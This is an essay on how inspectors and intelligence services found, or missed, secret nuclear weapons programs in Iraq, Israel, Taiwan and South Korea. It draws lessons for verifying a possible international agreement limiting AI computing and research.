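# Lessons from detecting clandestine weapons programs for AI verification

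## What does it take to find a secret weapons program?

Verification means checking whether the parties to an agreement keep it. In arms control, the hardest part has been finding what governments never reported. For about sixty years, inspectors and intelligence services have searched for secret nuclear programs and, with weaker legal powers, for biological ones. They found some early and some late, and in 2003 the United States and its allies went to war partly over Iraqi weapons that did not exist. An international agreement to limit artificial intelligence would face the same problem. If one party can run a hidden project, the others limit their own work and get nothing in return, and a government that expects to be cheated has little reason to sign.

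Interest in such an agreement grew sharply in July 2026, when more than 1,300 employees of the leading AI companies signed a statement called *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace" automated AI development, meaning AI research that AI systems increasingly carry out themselves. The blogger thezvi reprinted the text in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, along with endorsements from OpenAI and Anthropic. The signatories wanted the option to slow down but did not yet ask anyone to do so. They argued that competitive pressure keeps any one company or country from slowing down alone. *AI Safety Newsletter 65*, from the Center for AI Safety, reported over 50,000 signatures on a stronger call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be built safely and the public supports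 it. The think tank IFP found the employees' word "pacing" vague, but still recommended that government and industry start building verification technology and that US intelligence agencies develop ways to monitor AI computing unilaterally.

### Two routes to a bomb

Obtaining weapon-usable uranium or plutonium is the hardest step in making a nuclear bomb, and design and assembly are simple by comparison, according to *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023). Inspectors therefore concentrate on tracking those two metals.

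Natural uranium contains only a small share of the isotope uranium-235. Enrichment raises that share, modestly for reactor fuel and much further for a weapon, and a state can rearrange centrifuges that make reactor fuel to make weapon material instead. Plutonium forms inside uranium fuel while a reactor runs, and a state must then separate it chemically from the used fuel, a step called reprocessing. A uranium program therefore needs an enrichment plant, and a plutonium program needs a reactor and somewhere to reprocess the fuel. All of these facilities have civilian uses, so finding one does not show whether it is meant for weapons.

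### Declared material and undeclared sites

The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in 1968 and took effect in 1970, recognized five states as having nuclear weapons. Every other state that joined promised never to make them and agreed to accept safeguards. Under safeguards, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), an intergovernmental body, uses accounting, inspection and monitoring to check that nobody uses nuclear material for weapons. The standard agreement, called a comprehensive safeguards agreement, covers all nuclear material in a state's peaceful activities. The convention that bans biological weapons did not set up an inspectorate, and the search for these weapons has fallen mostly to intelligence services and informants.

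Safeguards begin with a declaration in which the state lists its nuclear facilities, describes their layout, and reports how much material each one holds and what enters or leaves. Inspectors then compare the operator's books with the state's reports, count and weigh containers, and send samples to a laboratory. They also seal stored material and install cameras so that they don't have to remeasure the same stock at every visit. According to Baker, inspections usually take place every one, three or twelve months, depending on the material, with the aim of catching a theft before the state could finish a weapon. For the most sensitive material, the IAEA wants a 90 to 95 percent chance of detecting a diversion, which means moving material out of its declared use. Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026) reports nearly 3,000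 field verifications, nearly 1,400 cameras and more than 24,000 seals for 2025.

Nearly all of this effort tests whether the entries in a declaration are correct, not whether the declaration is complete. A state can keep flawless records at ten plants while building an eleventh in secret. The eleventh would be an undeclared facility, a site that the state had a duty to report but didn't.

The designers of the IAEA's safeguards knew that inspectors could miss a fully separate secret program. *The IAEA's Safeguards System as the Non-Proliferation Treaty's Verification Mechanism* (Carlson, Kuchinov and Shea, 2020) describes their reasoning. The IAEA assumed that a cheating state would have hidden plants and might move material between these and its declared ones, which would leave a discrepancy in the accounts that inspectors could find. But a state might also build a chain of plants that had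 no contact with any declared site. The IAEA thought that inspectors would then have nothing to observe, and that governments would not tolerate an international police force searching their territory. It counted on other states to detect such a chain through their own intelligence and pass the information on.

The comprehensive agreement did contain one tool for such cases, the special inspection. If information from the state and from routine inspections is not enough, the IAEA can request additional access, including to places the state never declared. But it must first consult the state, and it has to know which place to ask for.

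After Iraq's hidden program was discovered in 1991, governments negotiated a supplement to existing safeguards, the Additional Protocol, and the IAEA's board approved its model text in 1997. A state that accepts it must report much more: uranium mines, research on the fuel cycle, the manufacture of equipment such as centrifuges, and every building on a nuclear site. Inspectors may visit these places, normally with 24 hours' notice, or as little as two hours' if they are already inspecting the site, according to the IAEA's overview. They may also go to other locations for environmental sampling, in which they collect dust, soil, water or air and test it for traces of nuclear work. They often collect dust by wiping a cloth across a wall.

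These powers have limits. Baker notes that at a location the state had no duty to report, inspectors must begin by taking samples and may look further only if the results don't settle the question. A state that cannot provide access need only make every reasonable effort to satisfy the IAEA some other way, for instance at a neighbouring location. The IAEA's board must approve sampling across a wide area. The Protocol is also voluntary, and by the IAEA's count, 137 of the 182 states with comprehensive agreements had a Protocol in force in 2024.

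The IAEA's annual conclusions illustrate the difference between correct and complete. For 2025, according to the European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)*, the IAEA concluded that all nuclear material in 75 states had stayed in peaceful use. It was still evaluating whether it could conclude the same for another 63 states that had accepted both agreements. States without the Protocol can at best get a conclusion about the material they declared. The IAEA therefore offers no assurance that hidden sites do not exist in well over half of the states under safeguards. This does not imply that those states are cheating, because the broader conclusion requires much more evidence. The IAEA can also become unable to verify declared material if a government stops cooperating, as happened in 2025 with highly enriched uranium that Iran had earlier reported.

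### Noticing and proving

Baker divides the search for undeclared sites into finding a reason for suspicion and then resolving that suspicion. Different people usually handle the two steps, using different tools.

A channel is any source of information about a hidden program. National technical means are a state's own satellites, sensors and signal interception, used to check on other states. Human sources are the spies, defectors, dissidents and whistleblowers who supply information from inside. Purchase records matter because few programs can make everything at home, and an odd order for specialized parts may be the earliest sign of a plant. Anyone can study commercial satellite images, scientific papers and trade statistics. Inspections add samples, interviews and the state's declaration. Baker considers a declaration useful even when it is false, because the state has to tell detailed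 lies and a visit to a single facility may expose one of them.

Some of these channels cover a whole country cheaply but raise many false alarms, while others are reliable but too expensive to use everywhere. It makes sense to start with the cheap channels and use the reliable ones to check what they flag. Baker compares this to pooled testing for a disease, in which a cheap test screens many people and a precise test then checks the few it flags.

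A hypothetical example shows why the order matters. Suppose a country has 10,000 industrial buildings, one of which conceals an enrichment plant. Analysts of satellite images have a 90 percent chance of flagging the plant, and they wrongly flag 1 percent of the other buildings. That produces about a hundred false leads, so each lead has less than a 1 percent chance of being the plant. This is too little evidence to accuse a government, but it narrows the search enough for inspectors to visit every flagged building with sampling kits, which they could never do for all 10,000. The search still fails one time in ten, because the analysts miss the plant and inspectors never visit it.

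That missed plant would be a false negative, a program that exists but that the search does not find. A false positive is a report of a program that does not exist. Governments with secret weapons programs try to cause false negatives through what intelligence services call denial and deception, which means hiding the real activity and planting a false picture of it. False positives risk a needless war, and repeated false alarms may lead governments to ignore a true one. When an accusation turns out to be wrong, the error is public, but a program that nobody ever found appears in no list of failures, so any count of past misses is a minimum.

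In the nuclear field, national intelligence agencies have been mainly responsible for noticing secret programs. Carlson and his co-authors call it unrealistic to expect the IAEA to detect undeclared activities without help. They write that information from states has been very important in most and perhaps all of the cases in which a state was found to be breaking its safeguards obligations. But a tip is not proof, because an image may be ambiguous and a document may be forged. An agency will also struggle to persuade third countries if it will not reveal its methods and its government has interests in the matter. Inspectors give a finding the credibility that intelligence lacks, which is one reason to send them even to a site that some government already knows about.

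Under the model agreement, the IAEA can refer a state to the UN Security Council without finding a bomb or showing that missing material went into one. It is enough that the agency cannot verify that no material was diverted, so a state's refusal to give inspectors access can itself become grounds for referral. In practice, Baker observes, the IAEA does not refer every anomaly or refusal, and seems to reserve referral for cases with fairly clear evidence of a serious violation.

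### What an AI verifier would look for

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) applies the same division to AI. It considers rules on large-scale computing, meaning the use of thousands of AI chips for several months. A verifier would have to confirm that owners use those chips as declared. It would also have to establish that there are no undeclared uses in known data centers, in hidden ones, or on a large number of chips spread across many smaller sites. In practice, the verifier would look for chips, data centers and research teams.

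AI chips are the specialized processors on which companies train and run AI models. Because chip models differ in computing power, analysts often convert them into H100-equivalents, a unit of AI computing capacity equal to one Nvidia H100 chip. Chips are AI's closest equivalent to nuclear material, because large projects need them and inspectors could in principle keep an inventory of them. Unlike uranium and plutonium, however, chips emit no radiation, and Baker's 2023 study names rarity and radiation as the reasons those materials are unusually easy to track.

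Like an enrichment plant, a data center (the building that houses, powers and cools the chips) is large and fixed in place, and many similar facilities are lawful. Finding one would therefore establish very little. A verifier would also need to know whether the owner had reported it and what was running inside.

Research teams are the hardest of the three to fit into the nuclear scheme. IFP's pacing proposal would classify particular kinds of automated research as dangerous and move chips and staff to other work, such as serving customers or improving safety. A team could break such a rule inside a declared data center using only registered chips, and detecting the violation would then depend on what its members know and whether any of them talk.

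Three of the six verification methods that Baker, Kulp and their co-authors propose depend on people: whistleblower programs, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. These need the least new technology, but nobody knows how well they would work, since much depends on how many people share the secret and how loyal they are. The other three rely on security features inside the chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things like power use. All three still face unsolved technical problems. Satellite images, a mainstay of the search for nuclear sites, appear in the proposal only as a less robust supplement.

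## Why did inspectors miss Iraq's nuclear program before 1991?

Iraq is the first member of the Non-Proliferation Treaty known to have used its membership as cover for an all-out nuclear weapons program. It had belonged to the treaty from the start, and IAEA inspectors visited its main research center, Tuwaitha, near Baghdad, twice a year without detecting the program. Inspection teams with much stronger powers uncovered it after the 1991 Gulf War. Davis and Kay, who served on those teams, estimate in *Iraq's Secret Nuclear Weapons Program* (1992) that it had employed roughly 7,000 scientists and 20,000 workers, and they put its value at $5–10 billion. *An Overview of the IAEA Action Team Activities in Iraq*, by Dillon and Baute, says only that the value certainly exceeded $3 billion.

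### A second program on the same site

In June 1981 Israeli aircraft bombed Osirak, a reactor at Tuwaitha. Jaffar Dhia Jaffar, the physicist who appears to have led the weapons program, later told inspectors that the raid persuaded the government to switch from reactors to uranium enrichment and to work in secret. This account suits Iraq because it blames Israel, and nobody has established what Iraq had planned for Osirak. Gsponer (2001), in *Iraq's calutrons*, writes that he concluded in 1979 that Iraq meant to enrich uranium. If he was right, Iraq's enrichment plan predated the raid, but he did not write up his reasoning until 1995, when the program was public knowledge.

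The enrichment research began at Tuwaitha in 1982. One method, gaseous diffusion, occupied three large buildings there until 1987, according to the Middle East Policy Council's *How Saddam Almost Built His Bomb*, and a second method occupied others. Inspectors repeatedly visited the same few declared places, which were two research reactors, a small fuel laboratory and a store. These took up not much more than a quarter of the site, as Thorne (1992) recalls in *IAEA nuclear inspections in Iraq*, and the inspectors had no routine right to enter the buildings next door. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Environmental Monitoring for Nuclear Safeguards* (1995), a study for the US Congress, explains that a cheating government might prefer to hide a weapons program beside lawful nuclear work because the lawful work provides camouflage and the two programs can share staff, utilities and guards.

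Iraq also cheated inside its declared facilities. It put uranium into a model fuel bundle meant only for display, irradiated it in a reactor and separated about 3 grams of plutonium. It obtained another 3 grams from fuel that the IAEA had agreed to exempt from safeguards. Routine inspection missed this plutonium work too, although the quantity did not matter much because a bomb needs kilograms.

Iraq built its production sites elsewhere. It was building a large enrichment plant at Tarmiya, north of Baghdad, with a copy at Ash Sharqat, and a center for designing and making the bomb at Al Atheer. To supply them, Iraq had accumulated nearly 400 tonnes of natural uranium that it never reported. It bought some from Brazil, Niger and Portugal and extracted the rest from its own phosphate ores at a fertilizer factory.

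### What the safeguards system assumed

The diplomats who negotiated comprehensive safeguards around 1970 left the detection of secret plants to national intelligence agencies, partly because they thought governments would not accept wider access for inspectors. Few countries then seemed able to build a whole fuel cycle, from ore to weapon material, on their own. Baute, who directed the IAEA's Iraq office, adds in *Timeline Iraq* (2004) that governments seemed convinced that states would keep their promises not to build weapons.

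The system relied on intelligence agencies to find hidden plants but gave them no way to tell inspectors what they found. IAEA directors had a policy of not working with intelligence agencies. According to Davis and Kay, nobody would have offered the IAEA intelligence before 1991, and it would probably have refused any that came. The IAEA had never requested a special inspection anywhere, and Davis and Kay found no record of any treaty member asking for one in Iraq or providing data that would justify it.

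The IAEA's statute forbids discrimination among members, and the agency allocated inspections largely by how much nuclear material a country held rather than by how suspicious it looked. Most of the inspection work therefore went to countries with big civilian nuclear industries, such as Japan, Germany and Canada.

Israel had complained about the growing cluster of buildings at Tuwaitha, and newspapers had speculated for years about secret work, though Thorne says no hard information was available. Politics may have made these warnings easier to ignore. The United States favored Iraq in its war with Iran, and people at the IAEA were annoyed with Israel over the Osirak raid.

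### What intelligence agencies missed

Even with good intelligence sharing, inspectors would have learned little about Iraq's main enrichment method, electromagnetic isotope separation, because analysts had ruled it out. In this method, a machine called a calutron sends a beam of electrically charged uranium atoms through a strong magnetic field. The field bends the path of the lighter uranium-235 more sharply than that of uranium-238, so the two land in separate collectors. The United States had used calutrons to make material for the Hiroshima bomb, then abandoned them for a more economical process. According to the Wisconsin Project's *U.S. Is Building Up a Picture of Vast Iraqi Atom Program*, American analysts discounted the possibility that Iraq would use calutrons because the machines had been slow and inefficient in the 1940s.

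Efficiency mattered less to Iraq because it had cheap electricity and hydroelectric capacity that often stood idle. Its engineers started from published American data and added modern electronic controls, which let them keep the machines running more than half the time. The method also made the purchases look innocent, since any research laboratory could buy the materials, machine tools and electronics. Iraq's state electricity company ordered rough castings for the huge iron magnet cores from a European foundry, with specifications chosen to avoid suspicion, and Iraqi workshops machined them to their final shape. By contrast, Iraq gave up on gaseous diffusion partly because it expected purchases of the equipment to attract attention. Davis and Kay leave open whether the quantity of ordinary parts should have alerted someone.

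By one account, intelligence agencies, the IAEA and independent experts all failed to detect the program. Some specialists still found it hard to believe after inspectors had begun to find evidence of it.

The failure to detect the centrifuge program is harder to excuse. A centrifuge enriches uranium by spinning it as a gas at very high speed. By the 1980s this was a standard commercial method, and export controls covered its key materials. Iraq bought them anyway, from many Western suppliers. Inspectors later found special steel, carbon-fiber rotors, machine tools with fittings made for centrifuge parts, and enough iron cores for 10,000 centrifuge motors. A UN inspection report concluded that some manufacturers may not have known that Iraq was the customer, but that the middlemen certainly did. Despite these purchases, Dillon and Baute report that Iraq had successfully operated only one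 carbon-fiber machine and had no working cascade, the linked set of centrifuges needed to produce useful amounts of enriched uranium.

The bombing campaign of early 1991 gives some idea of how much the United States and its allies knew. They hit every important building at Tuwaitha. They had also noticed Tarmiya, but thought it might be a centrifuge plant or missile factory. It had no visible air defenses or rows of fences, because the army had closed off the whole surrounding area instead. Early in the war, an American plane diverted from another mission fired a few rockets at the largest building. Reconnaissance then showed hundreds of people hurrying to remove equipment, which convinced the allies that the site mattered. They destroyed it in large raids, along with the identical buildings at Ash Sharqat.

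Air raids during the 1991 Gulf War hit most of the factories that made uranium compounds and components, but important buildings at Al Atheer survived until inspectors had them blown up in 1992. The IAEA had known of one nuclear site before the war. A year after it, Thorne mapped nineteen, including a phosphate mine and test ranges for explosives. That list did not include the headquarters of the centrifuge program, in a former water research institute at Rashdiya on the edge of Baghdad. Iraq did not admit the site's role until 1995.

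### How the program came to light

The ceasefire resolution of April 1991 required Iraq to declare everything related to nuclear weapons and, in theory, let inspectors go anywhere. The IAEA formed a special Action Team, and governments began to supply it with intelligence, partly through the UN commission responsible for Iraq's other weapons. Iraq first declared that it had nothing relevant. When the IAEA objected, Iraq produced a fairly accurate list of facilities that the agency already knew about, but left out Tarmiya, Ash Sharqat and Al Atheer.

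When the first team arrived in mid-May, Iraqi staff readily helped it find the highly enriched reactor fuel that had been under safeguards before the war, some of which they had buried in farmland during the bombing. But at Tuwaitha, someone had stripped the suspect buildings, wrecked some of them further after the air raids, and spread rubble from elsewhere over the traces of the secret program. At Tarmiya, which Iraq described as a transformer factory, the inspectors noticed an enormous power supply and long rows of identical electrical cabinets that did not fit that description. They could rule out centrifuges but did not yet know what equipment the plant had held.

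An insider provided the explanation. The Los Angeles Times' *Important Iraq Nuclear Facilities Survived, Defector Says* (1991) reported that an Iraqi scientist drove up to an American checkpoint in northern Iraq that month and asked for asylum. Apparently the same man told his questioners that he had worked as an engineer on a huge electromagnetic separation project. The first inspection team had already photographed the main evidence at Tarmiya, but no one understood it until after he spoke, when veterans of the American calutron program studied the photographs and began to make sense of the power supply.

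Insiders were not always right. Another report pointed to an underground plutonium reactor in Salah al-Din province, north of Baghdad, but a detailed search found no underground facility, according to the United Nations record of the tenth inspection.

Aerial reconnaissance provided the next lead by showing that, as soon as the first team left, Iraqi crews dug up large metal discs near Tuwaitha and trucked them away. The second team tried to find the discs. On June 23 guards turned it away from an army base, and by the time they opened the gates three days later, the base was empty. On June 28 the team arrived unannounced at another base, near Fallujah. Guards again refused entry but let a few inspectors climb a water tower, from which they saw about a hundred trucks leaving through the back. Two other inspectors drove around the base and photographed the convoy. Iraqi security men fired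 on them and searched them, but the inspectors kept the film. The discs were magnet poles for calutrons, and the IAEA reported that the team had concluded Iraq had an undeclared electromagnetic enrichment program.

Laboratories were reaching the same conclusion by analyzing dust. According to the IAEA, the bombing had made ordinary sampling impossible, so inspectors improvised by wiping damaged equipment with cotton cloths. The laboratories found uranium whose mix of isotopes matched nothing that Iraq had declared. Some of it contained far less uranium-235 than the waste from any commercial enrichment plant. Material from one calutron collector had only 0.06 percent, compared with about 0.3 percent in commercial waste. Only electromagnetic or laser separation could produce such waste, and nobody believed that Iraq had mastered laser separation. The Office of Technology Assessment credits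 these analyses with a key role in disproving Iraq's cover stories. It also reports that the methods were so sensitive that particles shed at several sites by a visiting American scientist, who had carried them from his home laboratory, produced false readings.

On July 7, under threat of tighter sanctions, Iraq admitted to its enrichment work and disclosed the unreported uranium, but it still insisted that the program was peaceful. Inspectors needed documents to test that claim, but Iraq had cleared nearly all paper from the sites they visited.

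In September, a team of 45 led by Kay used intelligence from governments to search buildings in central Baghdad without notice. On September 23 it found trunks of technical reports on an implosion bomb, in which explosives squeeze a core of uranium or plutonium until it can sustain a nuclear explosion. Iraqi officials seized the papers and returned them overnight with some missing, but inspectors had hidden a few in their clothes. One of these, a progress report, identified Al Atheer as the place where Iraq would develop and make the weapon. The next day the team found purchasing and personnel records in a building across the street from hotels that earlier teams had used for months. Iraqi forces held the inspectors in a parking lot for four days before letting them take the documents. In October Iraq acknowledged its weapons research.

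The standoff also showed a drawback of mixing inspection with intelligence. Kay's team reported its findings to the US State Department by satellite telephone from the parking lot. According to the Los Angeles Times (1992), Iraq's deputy prime minister called Kay a CIA agent, and the United Nations later apologized for the direct reports to Washington.

Iraq's intentions are clearer than how close it had come to a bomb. Davis and Kay's article gives 18 to 30 months until Iraq would have had enough enriched uranium. That estimate depended on the Tarmiya plant, which was running only 8 of a planned 70 separators when the war began. Iraq declared a total output of some 600 grams of uranium, enriched to only about 4 percent. It had been adding roughly one separator a month, and at that pace the other 62 would have taken about five years, so the estimate assumes much faster progress. In 1995 Iraq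 admitted that after invading Kuwait in 1990 it had also begun a crash project to make one bomb from its safeguarded reactor fuel. Inspectors came only twice a year, so Iraq might have had months to work before they noticed the fuel was gone. The fuel was still intact when they checked it in May 1991.

### The reforms

The Action Team's rights went far beyond anything a state would voluntarily concede, as Dillon and Baute note, so they could not serve as a model for ordinary safeguards. In 1993 the IAEA began a review, Programme 93+2, to find out which of the methods governments would accept in peacetime. It tested environmental sampling in countries that volunteered. *Key Tools for Nuclear Inspections* (IAEA Bulletin, 2002) dates the technique's regular use in inspections to 1996, at first under existing comprehensive agreements. The agency's director general told the UN that the Additional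 Protocol of 1997 would give the inspection system "added teeth". The protocol supplied the new legal authority that other changes needed.

The Protocol makes states report much of what Iraq had been able to leave out, including the enrichment laboratories at Tuwaitha, the uranium extraction at the fertilizer plant and the manufacture of centrifuge parts. Baute argues that with such powers inspectors would have prevented most of the secret work at Tuwaitha. That seems plausible, especially if inspectors could also take samples, since workers carry particles from one room to another and even thorough washing rarely removes them all.

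It is much less clear that the reforms would have exposed Tarmiya or Rashdiya. Neither was on a declared nuclear site, and a government willing to hide an enrichment plant would also leave it out of a longer declaration. Sampling works best inside a building, and the Office of Technology Assessment judged that monitoring the air across a whole country would be very expensive. Inspectors would still have needed someone to tell them where to go. The IAEA's new willingness to use intelligence from governments, and their willingness to share it, may therefore have mattered as much as the Protocol.

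## Why did US visits to Dimona fail when pressure on Taiwan and South Korea worked?

Israel, Taiwan and South Korea were all friends of the United States when they began secret work toward nuclear weapons. All three wanted plutonium, so each needed a reactor and a reprocessing plant. Washington could ask them questions, send scientists and threaten to withhold help. It stopped Taiwan and South Korea before either had a bomb, but Israel assembled its first devices in 1967, about a month after American scientists toured its reactor and found nothing wrong.

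### A late discovery

In 1955 David Ben-Gurion, Israel's prime minister, started looking for a way to build nuclear weapons. Israel secretly agreed in October 1957 to buy a large plutonium-producing reactor from France, and by 1958 builders were excavating the site near Dimona, in the Negev desert. The United States did not work out what they were building until late 1960. *The U.S. Discovery of Israel's Secret Nuclear Project* (Cohen and Burr, 2015) traces the delay through documents collected by the National Security Archive, a research group that publishes declassified US records.

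American officials had received clues much earlier. In April 1958 the head of Israel's atomic energy commission told a US diplomat that Israel planned an "experimental" reactor. Analysts assumed he meant a small research reactor that an American company was building for Israel, and the State Department filed the report under general research instead of nuclear energy. In June 1959 Norway's foreign ministry told an official of the US Atomic Energy Commission that Norway was selling Israel heavy water, which allows a reactor to run on natural uranium. Senior officials did not see the record of the conversation until December 1960.

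A chance remark in July 1960 led to an inquiry. An employee of the company building the small reactor told diplomats at the US embassy he had heard from an Israeli oil executive that French workers were building a much larger one near Beersheba. The news took weeks to reach nuclear specialists in Washington, and their follow-up questions went out with only routine priority. An official at France's atomic energy commission denied any involvement. Israeli officials described the site as a textile plant, a metallurgical laboratory and a weather station. Addy Cohen, a Treasury official, improvised the textile plant story when Americans on a helicopter tour asked him about the construction. Later that year, American and British military attachés took photographs that clearly showed a reactor dome.

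On December 8, 1960, a US intelligence estimate concluded that making plutonium for weapons was at least one major purpose of the Dimona project. The Joint Atomic Energy Intelligence Committee's *Postmortem* (1961) blamed the late discovery on poor communication and analysis, not a lack of evidence. It found that the agencies could have seen through Israel's secrecy at least a year earlier. The declassified text does not mention U-2 spy plane flights, so it is unclear what aerial photographs had shown or who had seen them. Some former officials later told Avner Cohen that colleagues sympathetic to Israel had held back reports, but the postmortem treated the lapses as innocent mistakes.

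Cohen and Burr argue that the delay in discovering the reactor may have saved the project, because early American pressure on France and Norway might have ended it. When the United States did discover it, President Eisenhower had only weeks left in office and faced crises in Laos and Berlin, and Israel had strong political support in the United States. He asked for explanations and IAEA inspections but avoided a confrontation. Ben-Gurion told Israel's parliament that the reactor was for peaceful research.

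### Why the visits found nothing

Two scientists from the US Atomic Energy Commission made the first visit to Dimona in May 1961. President Kennedy wanted regular visits with full access. In 1963 he warned Israel's new prime minister, Levi Eshkol, that American support "could be seriously jeopardized" without reliable information about the nuclear program, according to the history site Bunk. Eshkol agreed in principle to periodic visits. *How Israel Deceived the U.S. and Built the Bomb* (Cohen and Burr, 2025) counts eight visits between 1961 and 1969, while the Jewish Virtual Library's *Israel, the United States, and the Dimona Inspections, 1964-65* (2020) counts nine.

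None of the teams found the reprocessing plant, which occupied six underground floors at the site they visited. The plant had been part of the plan from the beginning. The French company Saint-Gobain supplied it under a contract outside the official deal between the two governments, and very few people in either country knew about it. Builders finished it around 1965, and Israel began producing plutonium there the next year. Before American visitors arrived, the Israelis walled off the elevator down to the plant. CNN's *60 years of denial about Israel’s nuclear weapons program* (2026) attributes this detail to a 2024 Israeli documentary, which interviewed a former head of an intelligence agency that had supported the program.

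The January 1965 visit shows how the terms favored concealment. Eshkol had first asked to postpone it for about a year. American agencies calculated that a two-year gap between visits would let Israel produce 6 to 12 kilograms of plutonium, enough for up to two test devices. Washington insisted on an early visit and proposed stricter rules: at least two days on site, full access to buildings and operating records, independent measurements to check how much plutonium the reactor had made, and the right to verify where any plutonium was. According to the Jewish Virtual Library, Israel accepted none of them. Eshkol said the Americans must come as guests, not as inspectors.

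He had fixed the date nearly eight weeks ahead, which gave the staff at Dimona ample time to prepare. Before each visit, they spent weeks disguising equipment and preparing a false account of how they used the reactor. The Israelis also ruled out starting on a Friday, because they would have had to tell many more people about the visit. The three American scientists came on a Saturday, when presumably few employees were there to see or talk to them.

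The visiting scientists stayed for ten hours. In their draft report, enclosed with a State Department memo by Read (1965), *Dimona Inspection and Need to Implement Initiative to Prevent Nuclear Proliferation*, they acknowledged that they could not visit every facility in one day and had to cut discussions short, sometimes rudely. When they asked about uranium purchases abroad, their hosts said this was outside the scope of the visit. Israel had secretly bought 80 to 100 tons of uranium concentrate from Argentina. The scientists examined records and counted some of the stock, and could roughly account for about 25 tonnes of uranium at Dimona. But they could only check the figures that Israel chose to show them, a problem that inspectors later met in Iraq.

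The report describes no environmental sampling. Samples would not have helped much in January 1965, because the underground plant was not yet running. They might have helped in 1966 and 1967, though Israel could have attributed traces of plutonium to the research its scientists were openly doing at Dimona with a small quantity from France.

The scientists saw signs of a program in decline. The workshops that made uranium metal and reactor fuel had closed or were closing, the site had no approved research budget for the coming year, and its director said the reactor might have to shut. Some of this may have been staged. The team reported no near-term possibility of a weapons program, but advised visits at least once a year because the site could produce plutonium on a large scale.

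The visitors also shared American analysts' mistaken belief that Israel had no reprocessing plant and would need a new political decision to build one. They were therefore watching for signs that Israel was about to start a plant, when it had nearly finished one. The 1964 team thought that Israel would need two or three years after such a decision to produce a bomb, and intelligence agencies were fairly confident that they would notice. An October 1964 estimate concluded that Israel had "not yet decided" to go nuclear, according to the National Security Archive's *Declassified 1964 National Intelligence Estimate Predicts India's Bomb But Not Israel's* (2012).

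### What American agencies suspected

One group of American analysts was right about Dimona at the start. In a report of December 2, 1960, the Joint Atomic Energy Intelligence Committee said the site included a "plutonium separation plant". Burr and Cohen (2024), in *1960 Intelligence Report Said Israeli Nuclear Site Was for Weapons*, call it the only known US intelligence report to have said so without qualification. The estimate issued six days later was more cautious about the site's purpose, and estimates in the following years treated the plant as something Israel might build later. Nobody has explained why the finding disappeared, though perhaps only a few officials ever saw it.

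Suspicion of Israel never went away. In a February 1965 memo, Read warned that Israel might have succeeded in hiding a decision to build weapons. He cited its original concealment of the reactor, the shortness of the visit, its refusal to discuss uranium, and the nuclear-capable missiles it had ordered from France. Yet he advised in the same memo that the United States could wait until after Israel's November election for the next visit.

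The 1966 team allowed for a "bare possibility" that the reactor had made about 3 kilograms of plutonium since the last visit, and asked intelligence agencies to watch the whole country for a hidden reprocessing plant. In February 1967, several Israeli sources told the US embassy that Dimona had such a plant, complete or nearly complete. They also claimed that the reactor had been running at full capacity and that Israel could have a bomb in six to eight weeks. The State Department's intelligence chief doubted the timetable but urged the next team to investigate.

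That team arrived in late April. It is not known whether its members had been told about the sources. They wrote in their preliminary report that Dimona had no reprocessing plant, finished or under construction. Israel assembled two or three nuclear devices about a month later, as war with its neighbours approached.

Cohen and Burr ask whether every American official was really deceived, or whether some sensed the truth and did not acknowledge it. The records do not show which, but American leaders had reasons to welcome a report that found no weapons program. Kennedy and Johnson wanted to assure Egypt's president, Gamal Abdel Nasser, that Dimona was peaceful, hoping to prevent an arms race or an Egyptian attack. Officials told the 1965 team before it left that its findings would help reassure the Arabs. Evidence of a weapons program would have made it impossible to reassure them and forced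 the president to choose between punishing Israel and openly tolerating its bomb.

In 1969, senior officials under President Nixon considered confronting Israel, but he decided that the United States could tolerate an Israeli bomb as long as it stayed undeclared, according to the National Security Archive's *Israel Crosses the Threshold* (2006). He reached a secret understanding with Prime Minister Golda Meir, and the visits ended.

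The public got its first detailed account of Dimona from Mordechai Vanunu, a former technician who had photographed the inside of the plant in 1985. London's *Sunday Times* published his story on October 5, 1986. By then Israeli agents had kidnapped him and taken him to Israel, where a court tried him in secret and sentenced him to 18 years in prison. Francis Perrin, who had led France's atomic energy commission when it made the deal, then confirmed that Dimona had been designed for weapons from the start. Vanunu's evidence ended most doubt about the program but did not change American policy. CNN reported in November 2026 that neither Israel nor the United States had formally acknowledged the arsenal.

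### Taiwan

Taiwan began its weapons project in the 1960s, hoping to keep pace with China. It obtained a research reactor from Canada, similar to the one that made the plutonium for India's first nuclear test in 1974. The government seems to have wanted to be able to build a bomb within a few months, before Beijing or Washington could stop it, but had not necessarily decided to build one. The National Security Archive's documents include an American warning from 1971 that Taiwan could obtain enough material for a weapon.

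The United States did far more in Taiwan than arrange occasional tours. In the 1970s it imposed extra verification and made Taiwan dismantle its plutonium facilities, according to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Taiwan's Former Nuclear Bomb Program Revealed*. It also demanded the return of plutonium it had supplied and sought permission to ship the reactor's used fuel to the United States. Joint projects on permitted nuclear work helped American officials keep track of what Taiwan's scientists were doing.

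Taiwan gave in to US pressure slowly. *U.S. Opposed Taiwanese Bomb during 1970s* (Burr, 2007) describes a dependent ally that tried hard to resist and left Washington unsure of its intentions. In 1978 the US embassy concluded that Taiwan was still keeping the weapons option open. The United States applied most of this pressure in secret, which may have made it easier for Taiwan's leaders to back down.

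In the late 1980s Taiwan tried again and started building a secret plant to separate plutonium. This time the CIA had an informant near the top of the program, a leading nuclear engineer named Colonel Chang Hsien-yi, according to Cheung's *How a CIA informant stopped Taiwan from developing nuclear weapons*. His information was so specific that Taiwan's security service could probably have identified him once Washington acted on it, so the CIA helped him leave for the United States in January 1988. The Americans then confronted Taiwan. By late March it had stopped work on the plant and shut down the research reactor, according to press reports at the time. President Chiang Ching-kuo had also died that January, and the change of leader may have weakened resistance.

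Taiwan had started a new plant despite its earlier promises and the additional verification, and the United States relied on Chang, an insider, to expose it.

### South Korea

South Korea's president, Park Chung-hee, began his weapons program in the early 1970s, after the United States withdrew about 20,000 troops from the country. His government arranged to buy a reprocessing plant from France and sought a research reactor from Canada. The French supplier was Saint-Gobain Techniques Nouvelles, an engineering firm that had grown out of the company behind Dimona's underground plant.

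South Korea had to negotiate these purchases with foreign governments and companies, which made them hard to hide. After India's 1974 test, American officials looked more closely at what other countries were buying and saw that South Korea's orders fit together as parts of a weapons program. By the end of that year, the US embassy in Seoul had concluded that the program was in its early stages.

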